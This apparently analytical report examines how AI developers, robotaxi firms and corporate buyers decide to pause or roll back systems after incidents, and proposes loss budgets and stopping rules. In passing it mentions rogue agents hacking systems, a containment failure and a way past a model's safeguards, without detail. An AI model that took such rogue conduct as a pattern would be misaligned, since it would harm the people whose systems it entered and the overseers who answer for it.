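In early September, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that interrupted customers less often. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios linked the release to Anthropic's upcoming share listing and expected the company to publish its prospectus as early as the following week. Anthropic published it in October.

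Anthropic's reason was that the earlier versions had refused too many legitimate requests. It had already acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, that many users found its safeguards too broad. Customers had also complained about the cost and about having to let Anthropic store their data.

An 85% fall in interventions could leave customers just as safe. Suppose users send a million biology questions, 1,000 of them dangerous. The old safeguard stops 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 2% of the others, for 950 correct interventions and 19,980 mistaken ones. An 85% cut leaves about 3,140 interventions. If the new safeguard is more accurate, it can still stop the same 950 dangerous questions and wrongly stop only about 2,190 others. But if Anthropic only made the old safeguard less sensitive, many of the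 950 would get through.

The number of interventions is the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot use it to tell whether Anthropic became more tolerant. That would require the share of dangerous requests that got through before and after the change. The listing gave Anthropic a reason to please customers, but wrongly refusing requests loses sales with or without a listing. An earlier change is just as ambiguous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would sell models with cyber abilities similar to those it had previously called too dangerous for the public. Anthropic said it had since made "swift progress" on safeguards.

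### Which responses are evidence about deployment

| Response | Effect on customers | Evidence about incident tolerance in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at both firms | None at once, later models delayed | Weak |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No upgrade for up to two months | Shows the standard for a launch, not for a withdrawal |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Fewer functions, some interrupted tasks | Direct, shows a willingness to restrict a product |
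| Anthropic reduces interventions | Fewer refusals | Direct but ambiguous |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | No access to either model for 19 days | Weak, because the government ordered it |

The June withdrawal is the only one of these cases in which a firm took a model away from customers. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic believed the order was about a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Willison (2026).

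Anthropic's objections are a rare example of a developer saying what it thinks should not lead to a withdrawal. It argued that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and that no safeguard in the industry was perfect. It also objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is a poor reason on its own, because in the pause model the size of a service hardly changes the incident rate a firm should accept. Anthropic's better argument was that the repair would prevent very little harm, because anyone looking for those flaws could use another model.

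A firm that cares only about profit should be stricter before a launch than after it. In the original example, a firm that switched off its agent lost $2.00 on each task and would pause above 1.37 preventable incidents per million. If the firm instead delays an upgrade that would have earned an extra $0.20 a task, customers keep using the old version, so it loses only the $0.20. With the other numbers unchanged, its threshold falls to 0.38. It would therefore delay an upgrade because of a fault that it would tolerate in a product already on sale. OpenAI's different treatment of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, though the models may also have differed in how dangerous they were.

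### What investors learned and how they reacted

Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, nevertheless thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus can list many risks and still play them down, because a long list helps protect a company from shareholders who later sue but doesn't commit it to any action.

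Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to use its AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, a long pause in research for safety would be a serious commercial risk even if every product kept running. This helps explain why Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but wants other restrictions to cover the whole industry. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders cannot compare what it tells investors about delays.

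There is little direct evidence of how investors reacted to the talk of a slowdown. Jackson sees signs that they reacted badly, citing a fall in Asian chip shares after news about OpenAI. But chipmakers lose sales if laboratories train less, whether or not the laboratories themselves lose value. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September, so there was no public share price from which to judge whether investors thought a pause had made either company less valuable. Anthropic published its prospectus less than two months after disclosing its own pause, which suggests that it did not expect the pause to deter buyers.

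### Why the firms paused

On 7 August, OpenAI decided to slow development of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own framework required this, and that existing rule best explains the decision. OpenAI wrote the policy when its computing contracts were much smaller, and it still followed it in 2026. It acted once it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. In this case, OpenAI acted in line with its stated tolerance.

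The rule explains less of what followed, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas the September pause followed a containment failure and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by August because, it said, most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Updating an old policy is reasonable, but it also lets the firm change the limit now that much more money depends on it.

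A firm concerned about its franchise value, the future profits that a loss of trust could destroy, would be strictest about incidents that become public. The timing of OpenAI's measures partly fits this explanation. OpenAI continued its work during the early warnings and introduced its large measures after the Hugging Face breach. It announced the second pause within hours of disclosing the government incidents, which had happened months earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were preparing trillion-dollar share listings.

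Other details fit less well. Anthropic's freeze in April came before its incidents, and if OpenAI stopped training on 20 September, it did so before the bad publicity. Trust is also only part of franchise value. Nolan describes two companies competing to look careful while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave, and the users who threatened to switch after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 showed that this danger was real. The best test would be how each firm treated incidents that never became public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and its reviews could provide some evidence of this.

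Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down. But President Trump had said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". No official is known to have ordered either company to pause training. The withdrawal of Fable in June had shown how quickly the government could take a product off the market, which may have made both firms keener to look responsible.

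AI developers may have been influenced more by their own employees than by politicians. In late July, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a firm could have commercial reasons to listen to them, but the timing alone does not prove that the letter caused the pauses.

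Financial relief is the weakest of these explanations for the pauses, and Hsiao found no proof that it motivated even the laboratories' calls for a slowdown. OpenAI rents most of its computers under long contracts, so a two-week pause that postponed its largest training run did not cancel the rent. It also added monitoring that uses more computing power. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company that spent about $41 million a day more than it took in during the first quarter. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and did not need relief.

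If every laboratory agreed to train its next model later, each could postpone ordering new computers without falling behind, and the savings could be very large. Saving money is therefore a more plausible motive for calling on everyone to slow down than for pausing alone. Records of whether either company reduced or postponed its computing orders after August would help to show whether this motive played a part.

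## Who withdrew and who continued: self-driving programmes and corporate buyers of AI

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused training in 2026, which their customers hardly noticed. Self-driving car companies have had to take cars off public roads after accidents, and two of the best-funded programmes have since ended. Companies that buy AI agents usually have far less money invested in each one, and they often switch them off.

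### Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency but was not watching the road. The crash happened during testing, but the test exposed the public to danger.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The Information reported that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit emailed executives to warn that its cars were being damaged almost every other day.

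Uber stopped its tests in every city within a day or so, before Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, at low speeds and with two employees in each car.

Investors were still willing to fund Uber's self-driving unit after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a rival developer, in return for shares, and also invested $400 million in Aurora. By then Uber had spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving cars, according to The Information. The pandemic had cut demand for rides, Uber was trying to become profitable, and the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Those losses explain the sale better than a crash nearly three years earlier.

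### Cruise and General Motors

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco when it had its worst accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

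Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown all of it. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

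Cruise kept its driverless service running for 22 days after the accident, until the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misled it. The suspension covered Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country two days after the suspension. It later resumed tests with employees at the wheel but never reopened its driverless service.

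GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, then announced on 10 December that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", not the accident. The accident probably contributed to both problems, because Cruise lost more than a year. Waymo was expanding into more cities during that time, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

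GM's large investment in Cruise did not prevent it from withdrawing, though sources differ on the amount. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion since 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites company filings that give GM's investment as $2.4 billion and Cruise's operating losses as more than $10 billion. Cruise's losses differ from GM's spending because outside investors such as Honda and SoftBank had also put money into the company. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, and a rational firm should consider future savings rather than past spending.

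Staw's theory of self-justification predicts that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, would be slow to abandon Cruise because she had championed it. She did wait almost 14 months after California's order, but GM could also have been waiting to see whether Cruise would recover its permits and whether the tests would go well. The delay alone is not enough to tell escalation of commitment from the value of waiting.

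Cruise is a poor guide to what a developer with a popular product would do, because Cruise had little revenue to lose. Silicon UK puts Cruise's total revenue since 2016 at less than $500 million, an average of under $200,000 a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A pause would therefore cost Anthropic far more revenue than it cost Cruise, regardless of how much each had already spent.

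### Waymo's stops and its growth

Waymo, majority-owned by Alphabet, has more money behind it than either Uber's self-driving unit or Cruise had, and it is still expanding. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a $126 billion valuation, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). It has had repeated safety problems and has usually responded by changing its software or restricting where its cars can go.

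Waymo's trouble on freeways began in the spring, when its robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the recall filing listed more than a dozen such incidents and that Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

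The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

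Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin only after California banned its cars from freeways. It said it had restricted the other markets temporarily to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The California DMV has set no date for lifting the ban, and Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas.

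Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", whereas the DMV described "recurring incursions". The wording matters, much as Amazon's "user error" did, because an isolated incident calls for a small correction, but a recurring one suggests that the last correction failed. The DMV's description is more convincing, since there had been more than a dozen similar incidents by June.

A recall may not take any cars out of service. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished installing the software for police-directed intersections on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The repair for closed lanes was still unfinished. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls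 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, so counting recalled vehicles as withdrawn would wrongly imply that Waymo had shut down its whole service.

Federal regulators are also asking whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the repair on every car. The repair did not eliminate the fault, but it may have reduced it, since the later incidents come from nearly a year of driving by a growing fleet. For example, if the cars drove four times as many miles after the repair as before it and had twice as many incidents, the rate per mile would have halved.

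Waymo's expansion continued between the two freeway stops:

- In August a state regulator approved its updated passenger safety plan for a wider service area and a new vehicle, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).
- In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
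- In late October, about two weeks before the ban, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Waymo also took on its first debt in October, a $5 billion loan. The interest rate was reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*), and that margin alone costs $262.5 million a year. Octus' *Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders to Fuel Growth* had earlier reported plans for a smaller loan, which one source said would still be among the largest for a company with negative operating earnings. The studies of debt and workplace injuries suggest that such payments could weaken safety, but Waymo's freeway problems began months before the loan, so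 debt did not cause them.

Growth could force Waymo to become stricter about incidents. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to use some of the loan to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car kept entering closed lanes at the same rate, there would be five times as many incidents. A regulator that reacts to the total rather than the rate per mile would notice the increase, and Waymo would have to cut the rate by 80% to keep the total steady.

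Waymo has a good argument against stopping its whole service. It claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a complete stop would send passengers back to more dangerous cars. The argument is weaker for freeway construction zones, where a low average crash rate does not protect a worker from a car that ignores a closure. Restricting freeway driving addresses that danger and keeps most of the safety benefit on other roads. It also costs Waymo much less than a complete stop, so Waymo's willingness to accept the restriction is weak evidence of whether it would accept a complete stop.

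### Surveys of abandoned projects and rolled-back agents

Corporate buyers often abandon AI projects, but usually before customers depend on them. In an S&P Global (2025) survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe, the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Respondents said their organisations scrapped an average of 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

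These figures do not measure tolerance for deployment incidents, because the projects had not reached full use. A company might drop a project because it costs too much or nobody wants it. Cost was the most common factor in deciding which projects to prioritise. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) presents the 42% as a 2025 figure, but a later S&P Global summary dates the survey's adoption figures to late 2024.

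Persistence can also succeed. Lazzaro describes Tines, a software company whose team failed 70 times in a year before it found a sufficiently secure way for clients to use language models. The number of failures alone would have been a poor reason to stop, because they happened before launch, when they took up the company's time but did little harm to its clients.

A survey by Sinch, which sells messaging and calling infrastructure to companies, is more relevant because it covers agents already in use. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports answers from 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries. According to Sinch, almost three-quarters of enterprises had been "forced to shut down or roll back" such an agent.

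The exact figure is 74%, but Sinch specifies elsewhere that it covers only organisations that had put agents into production. About 62% of all respondents have agents in production now. At least that many must have reached production at some point, so between 46% and 74% of all respondents have rolled back an agent. TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less, they're seeing failures sooner* adds that the question concerned "at least one" agent, so a company that switched off one agent and kept 20 counts the same as one that switched off all of them.

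That wording may explain Sinch's most surprising result, an 81% rollback rate among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch's chief product officer thinks these organisations detect failures sooner, which is plausible, but they may also run more agents. If each agent has a 10% chance of a rollback, independently of the others, a company with 13 agents has a 75% chance of at least one, and a company with 16 has an 81% chance. The gap could therefore appear even if monitoring made no difference.

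Exposure of customer data was the most common reason for the rollbacks, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, which reposts a news report. In 16% of cases the company could not work out what had gone wrong. Many buyers therefore act on failures that are costly but recoverable. However, the word "forced" does not establish whether a regulator, a customer or a manager made the decision, and Sinch has a commercial interest in concluding that better communications infrastructure is the remedy.

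Rollback rates also varied by region. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) gives 63% for North America, and a companion Sinch report gives 83% for Asia-Pacific. Companies in Asia-Pacific could have worse agents, stricter managers or more agents, and rollback rates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Why buyers roll back agents and spend more

In the same survey, 98% of enterprises said they were increasing their investment in AI in 2026. Enterprises can do this while rolling back agents frequently, because each rollback affects only one of the agents their AI budget covers. Suppose a retailer spends $10 million a year on ten agents. It switches off one that leaked addresses, spends the $1 million it saves on monitoring the rest, and adds two new agents for $2 million. Its spending has risen by 20%, but it is no more willing to accept leaks than before.

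Failures can raise spending. Sinch reports that engineering teams spend most of their time building and maintaining safety systems, and a company that has just lost customer data is likely to buy more of them. Many companies look for another supplier instead of withdrawing. In North America, 85% of organisations had held active or exploratory talks with alternative providers of communications infrastructure.

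Most buyers still expect AI to be worth the money. In S&P Global's survey, 76% reported a positive effect on revenue growth, down from 81% a year earlier. A manager with that expectation can reject a faulty agent and still approve a larger AI budget.

The increases may be small. Milligan's *Verdantix 2025 Global AI Survey* found that more than half of 352 AI and IT leaders at large enterprises expected their AI budgets to grow by 1–9% in 2026, and 26% expected no change. These figures are hard to reconcile with Sinch's 98%, though Sinch surveyed people responsible for AI in customer communications, who may have more reason to expect growth.

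### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how easily a buyer can change course when little of its money depends on a particular system. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

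On 21 August, about four weeks after the announcement, the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and it let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

The bank had not published the cost of the bot, but it must have been tiny for a company that earns about A$10 billion a year. The small investment is not the only possible explanation for the quick reversal. The union had made the mistake public, and keeping 45 people costs the bank little. The bank also reversed its staffing decision without giving up AI, having announced a partnership with OpenAI the week before. Its mistake was to remove the people who could compensate for the bot's limits, which is a different failure from an agent leaking data.

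### What the cases can and cannot tell us about size

| Case | Money at stake | Failure | Who stopped it | Length of stop | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | About $2.5bn spent by 2020 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Uber, then Arizona | Nine months | Handed the unit to Aurora in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2023 | More than $10bn in losses by 2024 | Robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | California, then Cruise elsewhere | Driverless service never reopened | GM stopped funding in December 2024 |
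| Waymo, May 2026 | $16bn raised in February | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo | Until later in 2026 | Resumed freeway rides |
| Waymo, November 2026 | The same, plus a $5bn loan | Cars entered closed lanes again | California, then Waymo elsewhere | No end date set | Other rides continue |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Small, not published | Bot did not replace staff as expected | The bank, after a union challenge | Cuts reversed in about four weeks | Kept investing in AI |

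A firm can withdraw after a large investment, as GM did, but GM might have left sooner if it had spent less. Waymo, the richest firm, may have continued for reasons other than its wealth. Investors may have given it more money because they thought its cars were safer, in which case a good safety record would explain both the investment and the decision to continue.

The public record also over-represents survivors, because few people write about a small company's decision to stop. The California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with permits to test self-driving cars with a driver, down from a high of 58. Some of the companies that left may have done so after an incident, but they could also have merged or run out of money. Unreported withdrawals can reverse the apparent effect of size. Suppose 50 rich and 50 poor firms each have one serious incident, and ten of the rich firms (20%)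 and 20 of the poor ones (40%) withdraw. If journalists miss 15 of the poor firms that withdrew, the record will include only 35 poor firms, five of which withdrew (14%), and poor firms will seem less likely to withdraw than rich ones.

The cases also differ in severity and regulation. Uber's car killed someone, whereas Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. California can take away a robotaxi company's permit, but a retailer needs no permit for a customer service agent. When a regulator orders a stop, we also can't tell what the firm would have done by itself. Without California's intervention, Cruise might have paused a month later or not at all.

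Small failures are the hardest to compare because most never become public. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report certain crashes, but if a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything, the incident may become known only through a video or a recall. A company whose AI agent sends a few wrong refunds can usually keep quiet about it. Public cases therefore provide the most evidence about severe failures, where the size of the investment probably matters least, and little about recoverable ones.

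### A dataset that could isolate the effect of size

A useful dataset would start from incidents instead of withdrawals, including incidents after which the firm did nothing. For each one, researchers would need the date the firm learned of it, the damage, the number of tasks or miles the system had completed, and every later restriction. Someone who did not know how the firm responded should rate the severity, since people may judge an incident more serious if they know it led to a shutdown. The dataset must also keep firms that have since closed.

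The financial record would have to separate past spending, binding commitments, cash, and the revenue that a pause would cost. Researchers could then estimate how quickly firms act with a hazard model, which is a standard method for studying the time until an event:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × ln K + c × severity + other factors)*

Here *h(t)* is the rate at which firms restrict a system *t* days after learning of an incident, among those that have not yet done so. *K* is the firm's committed spending, and *h₀(t)* is the rate for a baseline case. If *b* were −0.1, a firm with ten times the committed spending would restrict its systems at a rate about 21% lower. The analysis would include firms that had not acted by the end of the study, and researchers would record stops ordered by regulators separately.

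The model's estimates would still mix the effect of investment with the effect of whatever attracted it, unless some of the differences in *K* were unrelated to safety. Late deliveries of computing capacity, like Microsoft's in 2026, could provide such differences, because some firms' payments would have begun while other firms were still waiting. Researchers could also follow the same firm and the same type of fault before and after a contract became binding.

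Even if every incident were independent, a study would need about 290 incidents from each group of firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between firms that restrict a system after 20% of incidents and firms that do so after 30%. There are far fewer public self-driving cases than that. Corporate agents may produce enough incidents, but the companies that use the agents and the vendors that supply them hold the records.

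## Setting limits for costly but recoverable failures

A company whose agents send wrong refunds or delete files can usually absorb each loss and keep the record to itself. An incident that does $100,000 of damage costs about as much as 47 seconds of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. No single failure of this kind forces a seller to stop. Managers compare the large, certain loss of revenue from pausing with the small harm of one more incident, and they can reach the same answer hundreds of times a year. In the pause model, the firm that had paid for its computing capacity would tolerate up to 500 preventable incidents a year, totaling $50 million of damage.

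AI developers and lawmakers have written most of their limits for events much worse than recoverable failures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at the "Critical" level, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. An agent that deletes a customer's database every week might never reach that level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ten thousand separate incidents of $100,000 would cause $1 billion of damage in total, but none would meet that definition.

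### Failures worth accepting

A limit can also be too strict. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish two errors in product development: persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. Suppose an agent earns a margin of $2 on each of 100,000 tasks and does $1,000 of damage. Under a rule that allowed no losses, the firm would give up $200,000, plus whatever customers gained from the service, to prevent $1,000 of harm that it could have compensated out of its margin.

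Small failures also show engineers where an agent is weak while the damage is still minor. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include near misses, which are events that could have done harm but did not. If a firm switched off an agent after every near miss, its staff would have a reason not to report them.

Neither argument justifies every recoverable failure. A firm learns nothing from an incident that nobody investigates, and investigation is not enough if nobody fixes the cause. NASA's engineers studied their burnt O-rings for years without fixing the joint. Compensation also matters, because a customer may accept some wrong refunds in return for a cheaper service, but a stranger whose server the agent breaks into has made no such agreement. The case for tolerance is good when the firm pays for the whole loss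 and someone acts on the cause.

### A budget that counts losses

The basic error budget counts failures, so it can't separate a cheap failure from an expensive one. A loss budget adds up the damage instead:

*loss budget = allowed loss per task × number of tasks*

Two hypothetical agents each fail 10 times in 100,000 tasks. Agent A loses the firm $100 each time. Agent B loses it $100 nine times and $500,000 once. The firm allows 100 failures (a 99.9% success target) and, separately, an average loss of 5 cents per task, or $5,000 in all.

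| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the error budget used | 10% | 10% |
| Total loss | $1,000 | $500,900 |
| Loss per task | $0.01 | $5.01 |
| Share of the loss budget used | 20% | about 10,000% |

Both agents have had the same number of failures, and both are well under a limit based on count. But Agent B's losses in one afternoon have used up the budget for 100 periods, while Agent A's losses are well within its limit.

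The firm should set the allowance in dollars, not as a share of its margin. In the earlier example, paying for computing capacity in advance raised the margin lost on each idle task from $0.50 to $2.00. An allowance of 2.5% of that margin would therefore grow from about 1 cent to 5 cents per task, even though nothing about the agent or its victims had changed.

A loss should count against the budget in full, whoever bears it. If the firm counted only what it paid in refunds and compensation, it could stay within the budget by refusing claims. Some harms have no market price, so the firm needs to agree on prices for them before any incident, for example $200 for each leaked customer record and $50,000 for each unauthorised entry into an outside system, even if the agent damages nothing there. These prices are somewhat arbitrary, but they are harder to skew than prices a manager proposes after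 an incident.

Besides a limit on total losses, the firm needs a cap on any single loss, say $25,000. Otherwise, managers could argue for spreading one very large loss over several years. An agent that exceeds the cap would immediately lose the permission that made the loss possible, such as permission to delete live data, but could keep doing other work. Counting failures is still useful, because a thousand $1 failures would fit easily within the loss budget but annoy customers, and a rising count may be the first sign that something has gone wrong.

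### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose Agent B's large loss occurs once in every 100,000 tasks on average. A run of 100,000 tasks still has a 37% chance of not including one, and in that case Agent B's record would look much like Agent A's. If the loss occurs once in a million tasks on average, that chance rises to 90%. The true cost is then about 51 cents per task, but nine out of ten such runs will show a cost of about 1 cent.

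One large loss isn't enough to estimate the average cost per task reliably. With a single event in 100,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the cost of such events runs from about $0.13 to $28 per task. Managers who want to keep the agent can call the loss a freak event, and nobody can disprove that from this data alone.

The agent would have to complete 30 million independent tasks without a $500,000 loss to show with 95% confidence that such losses average less than 5 cents per task. Few firms can wait that long, but a firm can reduce the largest possible loss. If hourly backups cut the damage from a deleted database to $5,000, 300,000 tasks without a loss would be enough.

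A firm can build this into the budget by charging each agent for the expected cost of the damage it could do, as an insurer would. Suppose the firm assumes that any agent with delete access will misuse it once in a million tasks, until the agent's record justifies a lower rate. Access to an unprotected $500,000 database then costs 50 cents per task, which is ten times the agent's allowance, so the firm denies access. If hourly backups limit the loss to $5,000, the charge falls to half a cent, which fits within the allowance.

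Growth makes past losses an even worse guide to future ones. In many kinds of accident, very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance that a failure costs more than *x* dollars is 100/*x*, so that one failure in ten costs more than $1,000 and one in a thousand more than $100,000. A firm with 1,000 failures a year should expect its worst to cost around $100,000. If investment lets it serve ten times as many customers, it will have 10,000 failures and should expect the worst to cost around $1 million. The firm now faces losses larger than any in its records, even though the agent is no worse than before.

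### Setting the limit before spending the money

When a firm sets its limit matters because a commitment changes what the firm could lose. In the pause model, reserving computers raised the firm's threshold from 0.55 to 1.37 incidents per million tasks. If its board wrote down the 0.55 limit before signing the contract for the computers and kept to it, the contract would not raise the firm's tolerance.

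Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether such rules counteract escalation of commitment. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise two sets of experiments. Simonson and Staw (1992) tried six techniques on people who had received bad news about an earlier investment. Three reduced the money people then put in:

- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them
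- easing people's worries about having to justify themselves
- telling people that others would judge how they made the decision

Carefully listing each option's advantages and disadvantages did not help, and telling people that others would judge the results of their first investment made them commit more.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five procedures meant to help managers drop failing new products. A stopping rule fixed in advance and a change of decision-maker worked best. Better information did not make managers less likely to keep backing a failing product, because they distorted it to support what they had already chosen. These results favour procedures that leave a manager less to interpret.

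Pala and colleagues' own experiment found slightly more evidence that information helps. They asked business students to act as directors of a supermarket chain and invest up to €1 million in a strategy they had supported. After bad results, students with no help invested €624,000 on average. Those who received a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how the factors affected each other invested €433,000. Only the diagram had a statistically clear effect, and the diagram and list groups did not differ reliably.

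A stopping rule can also make people more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a new car valve whose market share had slipped to 23.75%. Half of them had read that the share must be at least 25%. Although the valve had missed this minimum, 72.6% of the students who knew about the rule chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those who had no rule. The students with the rule also thought the results were less bad. Liang attributes this to the threshold becoming a smaller goal that seemed within reach and drew attention away from the original one. In a second study with a minimum of 10% and an actual share of 9.5%, 60% of students with the rule and 42.9% of those without it chose to continue, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

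An agent that has overspent its loss budget by 5% would be in much the same position as the valve. Its managers would probably feel they were nearly within the limit and ask for another month. Liang's students had only a number, and nothing happened when they ignored it. A firm can avoid this problem by having software remove the agent's permission when the budget runs out, so that managers have to argue for restoring it.

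All these experiments measured money invested in weak products. None varied the size of the earlier investment or tested whether people would accept harm to others, so they can guide the design of a limit but do not prove that it would prevent incidents.

### A decision-maker who did not approve the investment

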